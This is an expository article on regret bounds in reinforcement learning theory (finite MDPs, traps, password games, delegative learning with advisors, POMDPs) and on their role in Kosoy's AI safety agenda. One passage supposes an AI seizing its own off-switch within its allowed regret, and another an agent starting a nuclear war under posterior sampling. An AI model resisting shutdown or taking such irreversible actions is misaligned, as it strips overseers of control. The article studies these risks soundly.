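# Learning guarantees beyond finite Markov decision processes: partially observable and incomplete environment models

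## Learning guarantees and the finite MDP

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, observes the result and collects reward. A learning guarantee is a theorem that limits how much reward the agent can lose by starting out ignorant of its environment, compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start. Most such theorems assume that the environment is a finite Markov decision process (finite MDP). A finite MDP has finitely many states, the agent can see which state it is in, and the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action.

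These theorems matter to AI safety because of the learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme that Vanessa Kosoy set out in 2018. It aims for a mathematical theory of agents good enough to prove that a given AI design will do what its users want. But the world such a system would work in is not a finite MDP, because an agent sees only part of it and it contains other agents as complicated as the learner. Researchers have therefore looked for guarantees in richer models, which allow hidden states or continuous quantities, or leave part of the environment unspecified. The theory works best for finite MDPs, and most of the vocabulary used for the richer models comes from the finite case.

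### Environments, policies and regret

At each time step the agent picks an action a from a finite set and then receives an observation o from another finite set. The history h is the sequence of actions and observations so far. An *environment* is a rule μ(o | h, a) that gives the probability of each next observation, given the history and the action just taken. A *policy* is a rule π(a | h) that gives the probability of each next action, given the history. The probability of a history is the product of these action and observation probabilities over its steps, so a policy and an environment together determine every expected value.

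The 2025 primer *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with a bird and three levers that may release seeds. Each lever could have a fixed chance of releasing them, but the definition does not require it. For example, a lever could release seeds with certainty if the bird last pressed a different lever, and with probability one half otherwise.

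The agent's goal enters through a *reward* r between 0 and 1 at each step. (The primer counts losses instead, which comes to the same thing.) Over an endless future the rewards could add up to infinity, so the theory often weights them by a *time discount* γ, a number just below 1:

U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …)

The factor in front keeps U between 0 and 1. A γ near 1 makes the agent patient. The first hundred steps carry about 63% of the total weight at γ = 0.99, but just under 10% at γ = 0.999.

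*Regret* is the reward lost because the agent did not know the environment at the start:

Regret(π, μ) = max over π′ of E[U | π′, μ] − E[U | π, μ]

The first term is the value of the best policy for μ. The agent doesn't know μ, only a *hypothesis class* of environments among which it must learn. The class is *learnable* if a single learning rule, consisting of a policy for each γ, has regret that tends to 0 in every environment of the class as γ tends to 1. The definition uses this limit because exploration loses reward at first, and an agent that discounts the future heavily never makes up the loss. As γ rises, a fixed period of trial and error accounts for a smaller share of the total. A class with one environment is trivially learnable, but larger classes can fail to be, especially when they contain traps, which are actions whose long-term loss can't be undone.

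A *frequentist* bound holds in every environment of the class. A *Bayesian* bound is weaker, because it limits only the average regret under a prior ζ, which assigns a probability to each environment. A policy can satisfy a Bayesian bound and still perform terribly in an environment with low prior probability. Since regret is never negative, the regret in an environment μ is at most the average divided by ζ(μ). If ζ(μ) is one in a million, for example, an average regret of one in ten million still allows a regret of 0.1 in μ.

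For countable classes, the difference disappears in the limit. According to the primer, if any rule learns a countable class, then the policies that minimise average regret under any prior that gives every member a positive probability also learn it. The result does not cover the class of all MDPs with 20 states, which is uncountable because transition probabilities are real numbers, and it gives no bound on how fast the policies learn.

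Kosoy argues for frequentist guarantees in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an update of the programme. An agent that is optimal on average does well across a large ensemble of possible universes, but people only ever observe one, and the average does not explain why the agent should succeed in that one. Kosoy also notes that natural selection tested humans on gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can write code and design rockets. This is only a hint that competent agents satisfy some guarantee stronger than a good average.

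### With and without resets

In *episodic* learning the agent plays K rounds of H steps each, and every round starts afresh, as in repeated games of Go. The agent's *regret* is the difference between the value of the best policy from the starting state and the value of the policy it used, summed over all episodes. A mistake can reduce the reward only for the rest of its episode. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, proved that with S states, A actions and a total reward of at most 1 per episode, regret of order √(SAK) + S⁸A³ is achievable. This bound does not depend on the length of the episodes, and no algorithm can improve on its leading term except by logarithmic factors. However, the second term is 3.2 trillion for just 20 states and 5 actions, so the bound is uninformative until the agent has played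 more episodes than that.

An agent in the real world gets no resets, and Kosoy considers this harder setting the relevant one for a theory of intelligence. The classical performance measure here is long-run average reward. If ρ is the best average reward per step that any policy can sustain, the regret after T steps is Tρ minus the reward the agent has collected. If a bound on the regret grows more slowly than T, the average regret per step goes to zero as T increases. This definition of regret is close to the earlier one, with T in the role of 1/(1 − γ). Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, handle the average-reward problem by setting γ = 1 − 1/T.

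They also study a more lenient benchmark, which compares the agent's reward at each step with the best discounted value available from its current state. These bounds need no assumption about how easily the agent can move between states. They are also more lenient than they appear, because an agent that has entered a bad region is compared only with what is possible from there. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, make a related criticism of an earlier measure of the same type. When the discount factor is zero, an agent that always takes the largest immediate reward has no regret, even if it never moves to the states with the best rewards.

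### Why a finite MDP can be learned

In a finite MDP, the agent observes the state s directly, and two tables fully describe the environment: the transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) and the mean rewards r(s, a). The bird whose levers give less reward when pressed twice in a row faces a finite MDP, as long as the state records which lever it pressed last.

Any environment can be treated as an MDP by taking the entire history as the state, as the primer shows. But then there are infinitely many states, and the agent never sees the same one twice. With finitely many states, the agent must revisit some of them, and each return gives it another sample of what an action does there. If the agent can get from any state to any other, it can collect these samples wherever it needs them.

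Jaksch and colleagues turned this into a proof. Their algorithm, UCRL2, keeps a count N of how often it has taken each action in each state. From the counts it estimates the two tables, with error margins that shrink in proportion to 1/√N. Of the many MDPs that fit within these margins, UCRL2 picks the one with the highest achievable average reward (or very nearly). It computes a good policy for that MDP and follows it until the count of some state-action pair has doubled, then re-estimates the tables and repeats the process.

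This optimism is useful whether or not the model is right. If it is, the agent earns the best possible reward. Otherwise, the agent collects data where the model predicted reward, until the data rule the model out.

The bound multiplies the estimation errors by the reward they can lose. An error about where an action leads matters only to the extent that states differ in value. This difference is at most the *diameter* D, the largest expected time to get from one state to another under the best policy for getting there, because an agent in the worse state could reach the better one in at most D steps on average and would miss at most D units of reward on the way. The loss from a step in a state-action pair with count N is therefore at most about D√(S/N), where the √S reflects the S probabilities that the agent has to estimate for each pair. Over T steps, spread across SA pairs, the 1/√N terms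 sum to order √(SAT), which gives a bound of order D√S · √(SAT), or DS√(AT). If the agent could not get back from some state, D would be infinite and the argument would fail.

### What the bounds amount to

Jaksch and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order √(DSAT), meaning that for any algorithm there is an MDP on which it loses at least that much. For an MDP with D = 10, S = 20 and A = 5, and a run of T = 1,000,000 steps, the upper bound is 10 × 20 × √5,000,000, or about 447,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The lower bound is √1,000,000,000, or about 32,000. These are average losses of about 0.45 and 0.03 per step, where the maximum reward is 1 per step.

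The ignored factors are large. The full upper bound is 34 · DS√(AT log(T/δ)), where δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. In the example, with δ = 5%, this is about 62 million, or sixty times the total reward the agent could lose. The bound would fall below that total only if the agent ran for about 6 billion steps. The lower bound has a constant of 0.015, and its proof requires at least ten actions and a diameter of at least 20 log S, with the logarithm taken to base A. The example meets neither condition. Its figures show how the bounds scale and are not forecasts.

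Later work has closed most of the gap. Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, gave the first polynomial-time algorithm that achieves regret of the optimal order, √(span · SAT), without prior knowledge of the MDP. The span is the largest difference in long-run accumulated reward between two starting states, and it never exceeds D. Zamir and colleagues calculated that this rate holds only after span¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps, which is around 10⁷⁶ for the example if its span is 10. Their own algorithm needs span²S³A steps, or 4 million, and a variant given the span in advance needs 400,000 (again without constants and logarithms). Small MDPs with a finite diameter therefore now have bounds that apply within a plausible running time.

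The dependence on the number of states S is harder to remove. Even without traps, no bound polynomial in the diameter and the length of the MDP's shortest description can hold. Kosoy's 2023 article gives a counterexample in which an agent types n binary digits into a terminal. The right password leads to a state with reward, and a wrong one sends the agent back to the beginning. This MDP has a short description, and its diameter is small because an agent that knew the password could reach any state quickly. But a learner has to guess the password, which takes about half a billion attempts on average for n = 30.

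### From performance to alignment

Kosoy is interested in regret bounds because they guarantee performance with respect to some reward. If that reward expresses what people want, a guarantee that the agent will do nearly as well as possible by it is to some extent a guarantee of alignment. The reward can be a function that the agent has to learn about, for instance by consulting a human advisor, rather than a signal it receives. The guarantee then covers learning the goal as well as learning the world, which strengthens the argument because nobody has to specify the right reward beforehand.

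Kosoy wants proofs because there may be only one chance to get a very capable system right, and because experiments on weaker systems do not by themselves show how far their results apply to stronger ones. With a proof, the remaining doubt is about the assumptions, which people can examine. Kosoy compares this to computer security, where a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password.

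*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* expresses scepticism about how indirect Kosoy's approach is. For example, to rule out an AI seizing control of its own off-switch, Kosoy would design an objective on which such an AI would score poorly, then prove that the AI being built scores well. The essay's author would rather address such problems directly, starting from the algorithms.

The indirect inference has a weak point, because a regret bound limits the total loss but does not limit what the loss consists of. In the worked example, if seizing the switch reduces the agent's reward by 1,000 units, the agent can seize it and stay well within the permitted regret of 32,000. The inference therefore holds only if the objective penalises the act by more than the total regret the bound allows.

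### Realizability

All these theorems also assume *realizability*, which means the true environment is in the hypothesis class. For UCRL2, this means the world is an MDP on the states the agent distinguishes.

The bird example shows what happens otherwise. Suppose a lever gives a reward only if the bird pressed it on neither of its last two turns, but the bird keeps track of only the last one. If it alternates between levers 1 and 2, it will find that pressing 1 after 2 never gives a reward. If it repeats the sequence 1, 2, 2, it will find that pressing 1 after 2 always does. The frequency it is estimating therefore depends on its own policy. More data make the estimate more precise without making it correct, and the error margins no longer cover the true environment.

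An agent smaller than its world cannot simply assume that this problem won't arise. To plan with a hypothesis, the agent must usually be able to simulate it, so each hypothesis has to be computationally simpler than the agent. But the world contains the agent and much else, so it has to be more complex than the agent. Other agents add to the difficulty. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice the same way, the simulation never ends. Unlimited computing power would not help either. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, takes all computable environments as its hypotheses, but AIXI is itself uncomputable, so a world containing a second AIXI is not among them.

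Kosoy notes that there is a rich theory of learning without realizability for tasks such as classification, where the learner's choices do not change what it faces next. Much less theory exists for reinforcement learning.

### Do finite MDPs matter for AI safety?

A post on an AI-safety forum argued that finite MDPs are not a natural default for work on artificial general intelligence (AGI). Treating the environment as a finite MDP lets an agent store the value of each state, so it never has to evaluate the same continuation twice. The author considered this useful but expected an advanced agent to succeed mostly by ruling out plans without evaluating them even once, which the formalism does little to support. The author preferred to treat the whole history as the state and assume that the agent has efficient heuristics for planning. The author called the argument small and very disputable,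 and did not claim that using finite MDPs was particularly harmful.

Kosoy answered that finite MDPs are a good warm-up because regret bounds are easier to prove for them, and that some of the techniques carry over to continuous MDPs. A finite MDP can also serve as an approximate model. An algorithm could learn which features of the history to treat as the state, and if it can work with approximate models, the resulting MDP would be useful without reproducing the environment's exact dynamics. Another participant, who had used MDPs to study why agents with different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, reported that richer environments would have required much more work for little benefit.

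The post's author then objected to regret bounds themselves, arguing that no action in the real world is fully recoverable, so no agent that acts on its own can be sure of acting optimally. Kosoy replied that some actions are approximately recoverable, which is enough for a suitably subjective kind of regret bound. Kosoy also described good behaviour where everything is recoverable as a sanity test that a candidate algorithm for AGI should pass, although passing is not sufficient.

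The warm-up defence seems to me to hold. The post judges finite MDPs as a planning device, and they can be poor for planning but still useful for finding proofs. The other defence still needs justification. UCRL2's guarantee assumes that the finite model is exactly right, so it does not justify using one that is only roughly right. Kosoy's own proposal for filling this gap, already part of the 2018 agenda, was to keep the model finite and let it leave open whatever it fails to capture.

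## Checking whether a class of environments can be learned

For some hypothesis classes, no algorithm achieves vanishing regret, and enlarging a class never makes it easier to learn. It therefore makes sense to test a class against two small examples before trying to prove a bound. In the first, the agent chooses between two buttons, and a single mistake loses it all future reward. In the second, the agent faces a password prompt and can undo every mistake, but may need exponentially long to find the reward.

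### Traps

An agent must press one of two buttons, A or B, on a panel at the first step. One button leads to heaven, where every step brings a reward of 1, and the other leads to hell, where the reward is 0 forever. Heaven is behind A in environment X and behind B in environment Y, but the agent sees the same panel in both.

Suppose a policy presses A with probability p. An agent that knew the environment would get a value of 1, so the policy's regret is 1 − p in X and p in Y. These regrets add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. This is true for every time discount γ, because γ does not affect what each button leads to. Therefore, no learning rule can have vanishing regret in both environments, so no class that contains both is learnable.

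X and Y are both very short computer programs, so AIXI's class of all computable environments contains both. No agent, including AIXI, satisfies a regret bound over this class. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore treats traps as a fault in how the usual guarantees are defined, not in AIXI.

A class can contain traps and still be learnable. Suppose the panel has a label that names the right button, but each reading of it has an independent 10% chance of error. An agent that can read the label only once goes to hell with probability 0.1, so its regret is 0.1 for every γ. With unlimited readings, the agent can follow the majority. If the number of readings grows slowly enough as γ approaches 1, both the chance of error and the reward lost by waiting go to zero. Learnability depends on whether the agent can identify the traps before it has to choose, while losing an amount of reward that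 goes to zero as γ approaches 1.

Environments that contain other agents often fail this test, because other agents remember what the learner did. Unless something can erase those memories, the learner can never return the environment to an earlier state. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that conventional learning theory breaks down in other ways when the memories can be erased.

### Planning around traps

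An agent that can't have vanishing regret in every environment could still maximise its average reward under a prior. With even odds on X and Y, every policy does this equally well, but in larger problems the best policy is computationally hard to find. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports that once a class has traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. This holds even for a small number of deterministic MDPs with few states.

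A simple construction shows where the difficulty comes from. It uses a logical formula over n true-or-false variables, made up of m clauses such as "x₁ or x₇ or not x₃". The agent picks a value for each variable in order. There are m equally likely environments, one for each clause. In each environment, the agent goes to heaven as soon as one of its choices makes that clause true, and to hell if it sets all n variables without doing so. Each environment is deterministic and has only n + 2 states.

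Until the agent reaches heaven, it sees the same states in every environment. Its policy therefore assigns one value to each variable, and its chance of reaching heaven is the fraction of clauses that this assignment makes true. A policy that always reaches heaven exists only if some assignment makes every clause true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete.

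The difficulty disappears if hell sends the agent back to the start. The agent can then set every variable to true on its first pass and to false on its second, so every clause is true on at least one pass.

Kosoy suggests two lines of research. One is to look for the best approximation that an algorithm can achieve in polynomial time, as computer scientists do for other NP-hard problems. The other is to study an agent that can run programs and observe their outputs. Running most programs does no lasting harm, so the agent could learn about computations by trial and error and use what it learned to plan around traps in the outside world.

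### Password games

Some classes of environments without traps still can't be learned at a reasonable speed. In Kosoy's password game, the right password unlocks a state where the agent can stay and receive a reward of 1 per step. The reward is 0 everywhere else.

A password of 20 binary digits has 1,048,576 possibilities, and a failed attempt doesn't show how close it was. A learner that never repeats a guess needs about 524,000 guesses on average, or 10.5 million steps. Yet the game is simple by the usual measures. Its description consists of the rules, which are the same for every password, plus the 20 bits of the password. Its diameter is 39 steps, because an agent that has typed one wrong digit needs 19 more steps to get back to an empty prompt and 20 to enter the right password.

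It would be natural to hope for a regret bound of the form

Regret(T) ≤ C · Kᵃ · Dᵇ · Tᶜ, with c < 1

where K is the length of the environment's shortest description in bits, D is the diameter, T is the number of steps and C is a constant. K measures how much the agent has to learn. In bandit problems, where the agent chooses repeatedly among the same options and there is no changing state, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy had shown that regret grows with the square root of a similar quantity, the entropy of the prior.

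The password game rules out every bound of this form. After 10.5 million steps, the learner has tried half of the passwords and lost about 7.9 million units of reward on average. With K = 20 and the plausible formula √K · D · √T, the bound is about 565,000. With a larger C, the bound would still fail for long enough passwords. If T grows so that the learner can still try half of the passwords, each additional digit multiplies the loss by about 2.1 and the bound by about 1.6. Other powers fail in the same way, because K and D grow in proportion to the number of digits while the search time grows exponentially. The finite-MDP bounds still hold only because they depend on the number of states, which is more than a million in this game.

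Excluding password games would be awkward because they also occur in regular decision processes with few states. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* instead proposes changing the definition of regret. The password is random and the agent can find it only by brute force, so Kosoy would treat it as chance, like a future coin toss, rather than as a fact the agent should have learned. Formally, the million environments with different passwords become a single environment that draws a password at random. The benchmark is then the best policy for an agent that doesn't know the password.

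This lowers the benchmark greatly. Over a million steps, an agent that knew the password would collect nearly a million units of reward. The best uninformed agent has time for 50,000 guesses, finds the password with probability just under 5%, and collects about 24,000 units on average.

The proposal needs a rule for what to count as chance. Without one, the two-button panel could be treated as a single environment that places heaven at random, and every policy would have zero regret even though it goes to hell half the time. Kosoy suggests basing the rule on *sophistication*, a concept from algorithmic information theory. An object's sophistication is the length of the shortest program among the nearly shortest descriptions of the object as a program plus an input. In the password game, the program contains the rules and the input contains the password. The hope is that a regret bound could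 then treat the structured and random parts of an environment differently, but no such bound has been proved yet.

### Excluding traps by assumption

Most theorems avoid the problem by assuming a finite diameter, allowing resets, or using the lenient benchmark, which counts an agent already in hell as performing perfectly. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that if the class is general enough, algorithms designed for low regret in this sense eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. That may be acceptable in a simulator, but not in surgery or when controlling a spacecraft whose simulator leaves out some of the physics.

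In an online discussion of the 2018 agenda, Kosoy speculated that humanity avoids traps largely because it lives in a favourable environment, where a small group can hardly do irreversible harm to everyone. Each human life would then be like an episode. A critic objected that people also avoid traps by thinking ahead, as they have with nuclear war. Kosoy agreed that prior knowledge can replace trial and error, and was looking for a condition under which an agent always learns enough about a trap before reaching it. The favourable-environment assumption would not cover an AI able to do what no small group of humans can, and Kosoy acknowledged that the hypothesis is not a good sign for surviving AI risk.

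Another approach gives the agent some knowledge of what is safe. It might start out knowing a few safe actions in each state that those actions can lead to, and by trying them discover that other actions are safe too. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this expanding the safety envelope. The benchmark is the best policy that uses only safe actions the agent can discover this way. With a rich prior, however, the agent can at best discover that an action is approximately safe.

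### Delegating to an advisor

People know how to avoid the traps in the tasks they perform, but much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent uses this knowledge by occasionally letting an advisor act and observing the advisor's action and the state that follows. Kosoy proved a regret bound for this setting that doesn't require resets and allows the environment to contain traps.

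The advisor has to be *ε-sane*, which means that it never takes an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run, and that in every state it takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than ε. A sane advisor can still be mediocre. For example, if all actions are safe, an advisor that picks at random is sane for a small enough ε. An agent that always delegated could therefore have large regret, so the agent has to learn to outperform its advisor.

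The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses. Each combines a finite MDP with a description of how the advisor behaves in it, and one of them must be true. At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and tries to follow the best policy for it. This method, called *posterior sampling*, would be dangerous without further precautions. As the critic in the discussion of the agenda pointed out, an agent that assigns a 5% probability to nuclear war being good would have a 5% chance of starting one at each draw.

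In Kosoy's algorithm, the agent therefore takes an action itself only if the advisor has some chance of taking it under every remaining hypothesis. Otherwise, it delegates. A sane advisor never takes a ruinous action, so an action that passes this check is safe as long as the true hypothesis has not been dropped. After each step, the agent updates its probabilities and drops any hypothesis that has become too unlikely. This creates a small risk of dropping the true one, but if the agent never dropped unlikely hypotheses, it could act only on what it knew for certain.

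A sane advisor at the two-button panel presses only A in environment X and only B in environment Y. Neither button passes the check, so the agent delegates to the advisor and reaches heaven.

The agent doesn't have to delegate often, because it learns something each time it does. When it refrains from an action that is best under its current hypothesis, the advisor would take that action with probability above ε under that hypothesis and would never take it under some other hypothesis, so watching the advisor helps the agent learn which is right. The agent starts with limited uncertainty, ln N, so this can happen only a limited number of times.

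Kosoy proved a regret of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), with a number of delegations of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If 1/(1 − γ), the agent's effective planning horizon, is 100 million steps, these expressions come to a regret of 0.01 and 100 delegations. But the regret bound also contains the factor

(N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + A) · (t + 1))^(1/4)

where A is the number of actions and t is roughly the number of steps' worth of reward that a non-fatal mistake can cost. For 100 hypotheses, ε = 0.1, 5 actions and t = 10, this factor is about 5,250. The bound then drops below 0.1 only for horizons longer than about 8 × 10¹⁸ steps, even without counting a further unspecified constant. I would read the theorem as a proof that delegation can solve the problem of traps in principle, since no one could run an agent for that long.

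*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017), an earlier post, extends the result to countably many hypotheses, which are learnable but without a rate. It also allows for *corrupt* states, where both the advisor and the reward signal are unreliable, provided that the advisor's own actions never lead into one. I think the result also covers MDPs that are not ergodic, meaning that the agent can't always get back to every state. A commenter suspected otherwise because the proof assumes that every state is reachable from the start. But this assumption allows for states that the agent can't leave, such as heaven and hell, which are both reachable from the panel.

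### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

An agent can eventually ask for help in every state if there are finitely many, but in the real world it will probably never see exactly the same state twice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows infinitely many states, each described by n numbers. The agent never observes rewards, but it can ask a mentor what to do. Its regret is the mentor's total reward minus its own when both start from the same state.

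The main assumption is *local generalization*. If the agent takes the action the mentor would take in a nearby state, the consequences must be nearly the same as if it took the mentor's action for the current state. More precisely, the probabilities of the next state may differ by at most L times the distance between the two states, for some constant L. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually need similar treatment. Some such assumption is necessary, because otherwise the mentor's answer in one state would not be evidence about any other state.

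The agent uses the mentor's answers to train a predictor of the mentor's actions. In each new state, it takes the predicted action if the mentor took the same action in an earlier state within distance r. Otherwise it asks the mentor. For this check, the agent uses only earlier states where it asked for help because the state was unfamiliar. It also asks at random moments to keep training the predictor.

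A wrong prediction then does little damage. The agent takes an action that the mentor chose in a state at most r away, so the error changes the probabilities of the next state by at most L · r. In the worst case, this shifts probability from heaven to hell, where the agent loses all T steps of reward. The regret is therefore at most about T · L · r times the number of wrong predictions. A smaller r reduces the regret from each error but requires more questions, because the agent has to cover the space of states more densely. Plaut and colleagues balance the two so that the regret and the number of questions both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), apart from constants and logarithms.

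Both quantities become negligible compared with T as T grows, so the agent becomes self-sufficient while doing nearly as well as its mentor. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), addressed only avoiding catastrophe, not earning a high reward.

How quickly the agent becomes self-sufficient depends on n, which is how many numbers describe the state. When n is 1, the formula gives about 32,000 questions in a million steps. When n is 10, it gives about 534,000, and the agent would need 10²² steps before it asked at only one step in ten. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear for large n and suggest that data collected beforehand could improve them. They also assume that the agent can measure perfectly how far a state is from those it knows, which amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, something no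 one knows how to build. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that is simple enough for the predictor to learn.

### Does the advisor know what is safe?

Both approaches rely on a human, rather than the agent, to know what is safe. In the 2017 post, Kosoy conceded that the requirements are unrealistic for people. Kosoy also conceded that they make the formalism unsuitable for studying how AI could help prevent catastrophes, because the advisor must already be able to avoid any catastrophe. The mentor that Plaut and colleagues use doesn't have to be safe. But their agent's regret is measured only against the mentor, so if the mentor presses the button to hell, the agent can press it too without any regret.

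The critic of the 2018 agenda raised a related objection, that an advisor may have to understand the AI's plans and its model of the world to judge whether an action is safe. Kosoy agreed that this is a real problem, since a person who acts sensibly alone may not do so after taking over halfway through someone else's plan without knowing the reasoning behind it. Kosoy proposed that the advisor keep a diary of its reasoning, and that the diary count as part of the environment. An AI that learns to act only as the advisor might act would then have to keep the diary too, and the advisor could read it before taking over.

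The critic replied that an AI might be building a nuclear reactor with an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy answered that such an advisor would not build a reactor without first seeing an explanation of how it works, so the AI would not either. This is a good reason to expect the AI to write explanations, but it doesn't ensure that the advisor can tell a correct explanation from a merely convincing one. Kosoy presented the diary as an idea that still needed formal analysis. That analysis would also have to deal with hidden information, because both guarantees assume that the agent always sees the complete state, and an agent can't see an advisor's reasoning directly.

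## Adding hidden state: finite POMDPs without restrictions

A *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP) has hidden states, and the agent sees only observations that depend on them. The hidden state could include an advisor's unspoken reasoning, an object behind a wall, or an opponent's cards. Finite POMDPs are much harder than finite MDPs, both to plan in and to learn. Finding the best policy can be intractable even if the agent knows the POMDP exactly, and learning an unknown POMDP can take exponentially many episodes even with unlimited computation.

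### States, observations and beliefs

A finite POMDP has finitely many states s, actions a and observations o. The probability of moving from state s to s′ after action a is p(s′ | s, a), the probability of observing o in state s is q(o | s), and an initial distribution gives the probability of each starting state. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) makes the reward a known function of the observation, so the reward adds no information about the state beyond the observation. A finite MDP is the special case in which the observation is the state itself.

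The agent's *belief state* b(s) is the probability of each hidden state given the history. It changes in two stages. After an action a, the agent works out where the state may have moved:

b̄(s′) = Σₛ p(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

Then it sees an observation o and applies Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = q(o | s′) · b̄(s′) / P(o), where P(o) = Σₛ′ q(o | s′) · b̄(s′)

Suppose that a coin toss has placed heaven behind button A or button B of the two-button panel. The agent can read a label that names the right button 85% of the time, with independent errors. Its belief that heaven is behind A starts at 0.5. If the first reading is "A", the belief becomes

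0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85

and after a second "A" it becomes

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) ≈ 0.97

A second reading of "B" would have returned the belief to 0.5. The first stage of the update has no effect here because the wiring never changes. If a fault had a 10% chance of swapping the buttons between readings, the belief would fall from 0.85 to 0.78 before the second reading and rise to only 0.95 after it.

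At γ = 0.99, each reading delays heaven by a step and reduces its value by 1%. The best policy is to keep reading until one button leads by three readings. The belief is then 0.9945, and removing the remaining doubt would gain less than another step of delay would lose. This policy has a value of about 0.95, while a policy that uses only the latest reading has a value of at most 0.84. As Jin and colleagues note, the best action in a POMDP generally depends on the whole history, whereas in an MDP it depends only on the current state.

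### Mixtures of MDPs

The panel with heaven behind A is a finite MDP, and so is the panel with heaven behind B. In each, the visible state is the latest reading, or heaven or hell once the agent has pressed a button. But an environment that picks one of the two at random is not an MDP on these states. The chance that its next reading is "A" is 74.5% after a single "A" and 82.9% after two in a row, whereas in an MDP it could depend only on the latest reading. The agent could add the tally of readings to the state, but the tally has no upper limit, so there would be infinitely many states.

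However, the mixture is a finite POMDP. Its state consists of the MDP the environment picked, which is hidden and never changes, and the current state of that MDP, which the agent sees. A mixture of N MDPs with S states each is therefore a POMDP with N × S states.

An agent that is unsure which of several MDPs it faces therefore models the world as a whole as a POMDP. Partly for this reason, Kosoy wanted to extend delegative reinforcement learning beyond finite MDPs. The delegation theorem requires an advisor that knows the traps of the physical world. In the 2018 agenda, Kosoy considered it more realistic that an advisor knows the traps of its own belief state.

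An advisor that has read "A" once doesn't know whether pressing A leads to hell, but it knows that pressing B would leave it only a 15% chance of heaven. Pressing B is a trap in the mixture that represents the advisor's beliefs, whichever button is actually right. A theorem about such an advisor has to allow hypotheses that are POMDPs.

Kosoy's essay *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves a result of this kind for general environments. No agent can be sure of avoiding a trap that neither it nor its advisor can recognise, as the two-button panel shows, so the agent is measured against the policy that is best according to the advisor's beliefs.

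The agent's prior must treat these beliefs as calibrated, meaning that what the advisor considers 85% likely is true 85% of the time. An agent that maximises its expected reward under such a prior approaches the benchmark as γ tends to 1. If the environments the advisor considers possible also form a learnable class, the agent's regret vanishes in each of them.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence and relies on a strong assumption about the advisor. The more value an action loses, the less likely the advisor must be to take it, and this aversion must grow faster than t^(2/3), where t is the planning horizon. An advisor that merely favours higher immediate rewards meets this condition if actions have no lasting effects, but traps are dangerous because their effects last. The benchmark also includes the advisor's mistakes, so an agent can meet it by pressing the wrong button if the advisor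 is confident that button is right.

### Treating beliefs as states

The past affects future observations and rewards only through the current hidden state, so the belief contains everything in the history that is useful for planning. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs, and this MDP is fully observed because the agent computes the belief itself. If the agent takes action a with belief b, it sees each observation o with probability P(o), and the next state is the belief b′ updated with o.

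But the belief MDP has infinitely many states. On the panel, if "A" leads by d readings, the odds that heaven is behind A are (17/3)ᵈ to 1. Every value of d gives a different belief, and none gives certainty. In general, the beliefs over S hidden states fill a continuous space of S − 1 dimensions, and the agent may never hold exactly the same belief twice. The proof for UCRL2 fails because it relies on repeated visits to the same states. The agent also needs p and q to compute its belief, so it can't use the belief MDP directly when it doesn't know the POMDP.

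In the forum debate about finite MDPs, the post's author conjectured that a continuous MDP is not much more powerful than a finite one if its state space is compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and its transitions vary smoothly from state to state. Kosoy disagreed and gave belief MDPs as an example. The set of beliefs is compact, but finding the best policy is far harder than in a finite MDP.

### Planning in a known POMDP

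Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning over a finite horizon in a known POMDP is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and a PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. Planning in a fully observed finite MDP takes only polynomial time, because a planner can work backwards from the last step and store one value for each state and step.

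A planner for a POMDP can instead search all possible futures one at a time, keeping only the current branch in memory. It tries every action and every observation that could follow, down to the last step. With 2 actions, 2 observations and 30 steps, it stores only about 30 beliefs but has to search 4³⁰ branches, or about 10¹⁸.

In the satisfiability construction from the previous section, the agent sets variables without knowing which clause it has to make true. If the environment draws the clause at random and hides it, the MDPs for the separate clauses become a single POMDP. Planning is therefore at least NP-hard even when the agent knows the POMDP completely, so an efficient algorithm for all finite POMDPs is unlikely.

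Now suppose that chance sets every second variable and the agent sees each result before it sets the next variable. The agent can be certain of reaching heaven only if it can make all the clauses true whatever values chance picks. Deciding whether it can is quantified satisfiability, the standard PSPACE-complete problem.

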